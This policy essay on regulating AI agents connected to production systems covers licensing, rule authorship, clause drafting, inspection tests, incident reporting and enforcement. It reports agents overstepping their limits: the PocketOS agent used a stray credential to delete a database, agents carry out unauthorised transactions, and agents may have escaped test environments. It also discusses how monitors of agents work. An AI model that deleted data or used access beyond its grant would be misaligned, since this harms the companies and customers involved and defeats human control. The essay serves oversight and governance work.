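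Licensing software engineers has a discouraging history. Texas began licensing them in 1998. The following year the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. An American licensing exam opened in 2013, but its organisers dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so most programmers did not need a licence and few employers asked for one.

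The security specialist Bruce Schneier sees the appeal of licensing but doubts that it is feasible. In a reply to his *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), Petri Aukia argued that licensing works once a field moves slowly and agrees on its best practices. Work on agents hardly meets those conditions. Other readers feared that licensed engineers would keep newcomers out. Sharma concedes that licensing could create protectionist barriers and extortionate insurance costs, and that it would take years to set up.

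For live connections, the biggest difficulty is deciding who needs the licence. Sharma has in mind mainly the people who build AI, but Lemkin and Crane built no model. Adrian Gropper, another of Schneier's readers, suggested licensing those who apply a model, much as doctors are accountable for prescribing drugs that companies make. That fits agents better. But Lemkin was making an app by describing it to Replit's agent, a method that is popular because it doesn't require an engineer. A licensing law would have had to forbid his project or exempt it, and the exemption would cover many of the people most likely to leave a powerful token unsecured.

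Lawmakers could keep the useful part of licensing without requiring engineers to hold a licence. They could require a named person to sign for each live connection that can take high-consequence actions, and bar employers from punishing anyone who refuses in writing to sign. This would protect engineers who refuse, but it would not ensure that the signer is competent.

### Three authors for three kinds of rule

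Because each candidate fails at least one test, it makes more sense to divide the work than to choose a single author.

A public authority should write a short list of bans that prohibit agents from changing their own access, deleting audit records or backups, or switching off safety systems. Legislators can write this list without knowing a company's systems, and it should seldom need revision, so their slowness does little harm. They are also the only candidates who answer to people outside the industry. The six cyber agencies' guidance already supports part of the list, but it isn't binding.

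Standards bodies should write the technical detail, such as how to keep logs out of an agent's reach and how to test that the separation works. These methods change with the technology, and engineers from many companies know more about them than a legislature does. Even they can't write one list of forbidden commands that fits every system. Jing reviewed 82 doubtful cases while moving a policy gate from Windows to Linux. Of these, 43 could be expressed again on the new system, 21 depended on a different mechanism, 16 didn't apply, and two remained unresolved. Jing had picked out the hard cases, so most rules may transfer more easily, but a national list would still be wrong for some systems from the start.

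The deployer's own engineers should therefore write the local list of actions. At the retailer, the law would ban the agent from deleting audit records, and a standard would specify how to test the ban, but only the retailer's engineers know which folders hold those records and which of the ten tools can reach them. They would also set the $50 limit on refunds, since legislators don't know the retailer's margins or how many of its customers make false claims about parcels.

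Platforms can make all three easier to follow. If Railway never issued a token that could delete both a database and its backups, its customers would comply with the ban on deleting backups even if they hadn't read it.

### Objections to dividing the work

The EU divided the work in a similar way for high-risk AI, then postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A ban should therefore be clear enough to enforce before any standard exists. "No agent may delete backups" is clear enough, but "agents must have appropriate access controls" needs a standard to define "appropriate".

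Large firms could also capture the standards because, unlike small companies, they can pay staff to attend every meeting. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one firm could dominate now, because the filings to NIST came from companies with different products, including models, identity services and cloud hosting. They worry more about the choice of a technical design. Several companies want NIST to base agent identity on their own approach, and the winner would gain a lasting advantage because every competitor would have to build to its design. The App Association, which represents small developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut its members out.

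Competition between firms protects outsiders less than it protects rivals. Companies that disagree about whose identity system to use can still agree that safeguards should be optional, as most of the trade associations did. Standards bodies can reduce the risk of favoring one company's system by specifying a test instead of a design. For example, a deployer might have to show that it can cut off one agent within a minute without affecting the others, using any identity system it likes. To guard against weak safeguards, a public authority should decide whether the standard is strict enough before making it binding, and pay for consumer groups to help draft it.

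Experts may also write rules that make sense in general but fail at a particular site, as pipeline operators said of TSA's early orders. Letting the deployer write the local list solves most of this problem, but it also lets the party that gains most from loose thresholds set them. The retailer could classify a $5,000 refund as routine. If the engineer who has to sign thinks that limit is reckless, a protected right to refuse would help, and the public ban list would apply whatever the retailer decided.

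Some deployers have no engineers. A person who builds an app by prompting an agent can't write a sensible local list, and may not know that one is needed. The platform has to give them a strict starting list, with live data read-only and deletions on hold, and let them loosen it one action at a time.

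## Drafting a rule that can be inspected and enforced

A legislator can write "No agent may delete backups" without an engineer's help, but still has to decide which companies the ban applies to, what they may do in an emergency and how an inspector would discover a violation.

### Who the rule covers

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposes that governments require model developers, the services that run models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. As a developer, OpenAI benefits if others share the duty, but dividing it by control is sensible. For example, Railway decided what its tokens could do, and PocketOS decided where to keep one.

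OpenAI defines deployers as organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users. PocketOS used its coding agent in-house, so a rule for deployers in that sense would not cover PocketOS. A drafter can avoid this by applying the rule to whoever connects an agent to a production system.

The drafter must also choose what triggers the duty. A company's sector is easy to check, because regulators already know who runs pipelines and power stations. The United States is taking this approach for its rule on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, although *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described key details as still uncertain in September. But a sector trigger would leave out both PocketOS and the retailer. Headcount is another possible trigger, but it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do.

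The best trigger for the rule is the possible consequence of an agent's actions, which the drafter can define using facts that an inspector can look up instead of companies' own estimates. For example, the rule might apply to any company whose agents hold credentials that let them delete records about more than 1,000 people or pay out more than $10,000 in a day. This would cover the retailer, whose agent can delete customer records. A company could escape the rule by taking such powers away from its agents, which a regulator should welcome. The thresholds have to apply to all of a company's agents together, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by letting each of ten agents delete records about 900 people.

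### One clause in two styles

A prescriptive rule names the safeguard to install. A prescriptive clause on deleting production data might read:

> A deployer must not give an agent a credential that can delete backups. Before an agent deletes production data, two staff members must approve the exact request, and the deployer must have a backup that is less than 24 hours old and that the agent cannot reach.

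An outcome-based rule names the result and leaves the means open:

> A deployer must be able to restore, within four hours, any production data that an agent wrongly deletes or alters, losing no more than 15 minutes of changes. It must prove this in a timed test every three months.

The retailer already meets much of the prescriptive clause, since its agent can't touch backups and large deletions need two approvers. But the clause would also require two approvers for trivial deletions. If the agent removes 30 duplicate orders a day and each approver takes three minutes to check each one, the two approvers would spend a combined three hours a day on these checks.

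The prescriptive clause also allows some serious losses. An agent could overwrite every price with zero without breaking the rule, because it would have deleted nothing. If the retailer makes its backup at midnight and loses the order database at six in the evening, it complies with the 24-hour limit but loses 18 hours of orders, which is 1,800 orders at an even rate of 2,400 a day. The clause does not require anyone to check that the backup works, either.

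The outcome-based clause covers the overwritten prices, and the retailer could meet it without two people approving each duplicate. But it doesn't restrict the agent's credentials. The retailer could pass the clause's test in March and give the agent control of the backups in April, and an inspector might not find out until both copies were gone. The word "wrongly" is also open to dispute. If the agent selects the wrong 4,000 customers and two managers approve the deletion, the retailer could claim that it meant to delete them.

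A better clause would combine the ban on credentials that can delete backups with the duty to restore data, and let the deployer set the number of approvers. It should also define a wrongful deletion as one that removes data the company still needed, regardless of who approved it.

### Emergencies and revision

A company that requires two approvers needs a way to act when one is missing. Suppose a fault fills the retailer's order database with false records at three in the morning, the shop stops taking orders, and only one approver answers the phone. The rule could let that approver act alone if waiting would probably do more damage. A person, never the agent, should declare the emergency, and the exception should cover one request and expire within hours. The second approver should review the decision on the next working day.

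The ban on deleting backups doesn't need an emergency exception, because it restricts only the agent. An engineer can still delete a backup with their own credential.

Figures such as four hours and 1,000 people will become outdated sooner than the ban, so the drafter can put them in a separate schedule that the regulator must review every two years. The old figures should stay in force until new ones replace them, so a late review doesn't leave a gap. OpenAI wants governments to adopt agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities evolve. The regulator should also be able to use a review to relax a costly requirement that has prevented little harm.

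### What an inspector would ask for

An inspector could start by comparing the retailer's list of actions and their grades with the permissions that the database and payment system have on record for the agent. If the credentials permit an action that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete. A complete list shows that the retailer knows what its agent can do, but not that it has graded the actions sensibly.

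The next piece of evidence is a test of an off-limits action. The inspector creates a dummy backup and has an engineer try to delete it with the agent's credential. An engineer does this instead of the agent because the model might decline on its own, leaving the enforced limit untested. The engineer should send the request through the policy gate and also directly to the storage system, in case the agent can bypass the gate. Two refusals show only that those two routes were closed that day. There may be a third route, or the credential may be widened later, so the retailer should repeat the test automatically.

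To check the decision logs, the inspector first tries to change an entry using the agent's credential. The inspector then picks 50 refunds at random from the payment company's records and looks for each one in the retailer's log. A missing entry means that a refund bypassed the gate or that the log lost a record, though even a complete log wouldn't prove that the gate's rules were right. If 5 per cent of refunds were missing from the log, the sample would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but if 1 per cent were missing, the chance would be only 39 per cent.

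To test recovery, the inspector chooses the data and starts a clock, and the engineers restore the data to a separate machine. The clock should keep running while they look for the person who has the credential. A successful test proves that the company could restore those data that day, but a small test may be misleading about how long a larger recovery would take. If 20 gigabytes take half an hour, 2,000 gigabytes would take 50 hours at the same speed. The test also can't measure how soon staff would notice missing data.

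Finally, the inspector needs records of which requests supervisors approved or refused, and how long each decision took. If supervisors approved all of the last 3,000 requests, the agent may be excellent or the supervisors may not be reading the requests. Even if they refused some, they may still be missing dangerous ones. Their responses to dummy dangerous requests placed in the queue would be better evidence of whether they catch real ones.

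### The practices of October 2026

Several of the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 would produce such evidence. The agencies count an agent's significant undirected actions as a control incident only if those actions compromise the operator's limits on its task or the measures that ensure human oversight. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

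The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data are the target. One of their examples of a control incident is an agent that carries out unauthorised financial transactions, so the retailer could have one even if nobody had broken into any system.

The table gives an example of how the retailer might follow the practices at each stage.

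| Stage | Practices | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff | Restrict the agent's access and rehearse shutting it down |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checks on the monitors | Send an alert when refunds rise sharply, and test that someone receives it |
| Respond | Collecting and keeping evidence; stopping the activity | Save the logs and cancel the agent's credential |
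| Recover | Stronger containment before a restart | Close the gap before refunds resume |
| Report | Coordination with affected parties; notice to government; public information | Contact the customers, inform the regulator and publish a summary |

The practices on preparation are the most useful for a drafter. They advise organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses and wrong settings. If that advice had been mandatory, PocketOS would have had to assume that its agent would find the forgotten token.

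They also recommend drills. At the retailer, a manager might announce that the agent has just paid 20 refunds to the wrong cards, then time how long staff take to cancel its credential, find the log entries and draft a message to the customers. A drill can reveal that the only engineer who knows how to cancel the credential is on holiday.

Organisations should also score incidents and near-misses by severity. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so there is no common scale yet. If the practices were binding, a company could avoid duties that depend on severity by rating a lost database as minor.

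According to Johnson, the guidance warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. Chris Painter, president of the research group METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. A retailer with 2,000 agent actions a day has much less to monitor and could use fixed alerts and have a person read a daily sample.

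### What would change if the practices bound deployers

The practices mainly cover training and testing agents on long tasks with limited supervision, but NSA (2026), in its announcement, strongly encourages all organisations using such systems to adopt them. The announcement also describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", whereas the practices' definition includes actions that affect nobody outside the organisation. This difference matters little in voluntary advice, but companies facing a binding rule would argue for the narrower definition.

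The retailer's refund agent handles short tasks and pauses for approval, so a rule written for the same audience might not cover it. A rule for deployers should depend on what an agent's credentials permit, not on how capable the model is. Its definition of an incident should include harm caused by planted text.

A binding rule would also need to assign responsibilities. If Cursor's agent deletes a customer's data at Railway, three companies each hold part of the evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarification. Until then, the deployer could be required to report the incident, and its suppliers to hand over their logs within a day.

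Many deployers would start out poorly prepared to comply. Robert Saul, who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, wrote in an abstract for a NIST workshop (2026) that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors, which a small company may not be able to afford. The rule could require outside audits only above a higher threshold and let smaller companies submit recordings of their own tests.

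### Reporting incidents and near-misses

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordination with affected parties and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But they are voluntary, so a company can follow the other practices and never tell the people its agent harmed.

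A binding duty to report incidents needs a deadline and a starting point. The deadline should run from the first reasonable suspicion, even if the facts are incomplete. If it runs from the moment a company confirms an incident, the company can gain time by investigating slowly. Public agencies and large companies should also have to publish an address for incident reports, because OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to an address meant for tips from the public.

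Near-misses are harder to define. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that, according to the OECD, existing rules and databases disagree on whether near-misses count as incidents. If the retailer's gate refuses 1 per cent of 2,000 daily actions, there will be 7,300 refusals a year, and a regulator that received every shop's refusals would learn very little from them. A narrower duty could cover cases in which only one safeguard, or luck, prevented serious harm. The retailer would then have to report a case where the gate let through a request to delete the backups and the storage system refused it, but not a refund that the gate refused for being $5 over the limit.

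The same paper cites aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near-misses without assigning blame. A regulator for agents could similarly promise not to fine companies for near-misses they report promptly, and reserve penalties for concealment. Otherwise, companies would have a reason not to report the events that others could learn the most from.

The reports must also be detailed enough to be useful. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of 23 experts' views, concludes that many agent incidents will remain hard to understand or prevent unless reports record the agent's autonomy, its memory, the work it delegated and its interactions with other agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires fields on how the agent failed and marks unknown ones as missing, whereas the general databases it compares don't record this explicitly. In the PocketOS case,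 those fields might show that the agent took a credential from an unrelated file, which a summary such as "AI deletes database" leaves out.

The experts warned that detailed reports could leak confidential information and that attackers could target the reporting process. The regulator should therefore receive the full report and publish a shorter one.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists five criteria for judging a reporting system: an official channel, a legal duty, coverage of near-misses, arrangements for sharing information, and published records of specific incidents. Published records are the best evidence that anyone acts on the reports. The October practices cover near-misses and notice to government but create no legal duty.

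### Signs that enforcement is failing

Inspectors may collect all the right documents and learn nothing from them. A dispute over Delve, a start-up that sold AI-powered help with security certification, shows how this could happen. In 2026, *Delve*, an anonymous investigation by deepdelver, alleged that the company had given customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, which companies use to show business customers that their security is sound. The analysis found nearly identical text in 493 of them, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 reports of one type stated the auditor's conclusion in identical words, with the same word missing.

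Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain a shared typing error, and auditors often use standard wording for their conclusions, but templates can also hide a lack of checking. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman describes reports that differ only in the client's logo. O'Brien's firm competes for this work, but a regulator can compare reports itself. It should compare test results rather than wording, because fifty companies may reasonably use the same form but are unlikely to all restore their databases in exactly 47 minutes.

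Approval records can also reveal when a supervisor is approving requests without properly checking them. A supervisor who grants 100 requests in a day at four seconds each spends less than seven minutes checking them. Some requests are obvious, so speed alone proves little. It is more worrying when a supervisor spends as little time on a $4,000 refund as on a $60 one.

Frequent exceptions are another warning sign. If the retailer has declared an emergency on 60 of the last 90 days, it has stopped following the approval rule. The inspector should find out why before issuing a fine, because the retailer may need a second night-time approver or a rule that suits its work better.

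The regulator should also record who noticed each incident first. A company with working monitoring should discover most incidents before its customers do. If the retailer reports two wrong refunds in a year but its card processor has 40 complaints, the retailer's monitoring has failed or the retailer is hiding incidents. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. Johnson writes that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred during the summer of 2026.

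### Fines, suspension and publicity

A fine deters a company only if it is large enough to offset the chance of escaping it. The hypothetical company saves $25,000 a year by leaving out a safeguard. If inspectors catch one such company in 20 each year, the fine has to exceed $500,000 before compliance becomes cheaper. A large company could treat that as a cost of business, while a small one might go bankrupt and leave its customers without a service. Regulators also impose fines after the harm has occurred, often years later.

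Suspending an agent's access works faster and doesn't depend on how much money the company has. But if a regulator shut down the retailer's whole agent, staff would have to handle its 2,000 daily actions, which would take 100 hours a day at three minutes each. Customers would wait longer for refunds even if the fault affected only deletions. The regulator should be able to suspend a single power, such as deleting customer records, until the company passes a new test. This requires the agent to have separate credentials, which is another reason to mandate them. A wrongful suspension can be expensive too, so the company needs an appeal that takes days rather than months.

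Public reporting costs the regulator least and reaches people who never dealt with the company. A rental firm choosing a booking system could see which suppliers had lost data and how quickly they recovered it. But publicity has little effect on a company whose victims can't take their business elsewhere, and publishing a weakness before the company has fixed it helps attackers. Public reporting can also penalize honest companies if those that report most look the most dangerous.

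The regulator could publish incident reports once the company has fixed the fault, and reports of near-misses without company names. It could suspend any power that fails a test, and reserve large fines for companies that hide incidents, falsify evidence or restore a suspended power without permission.
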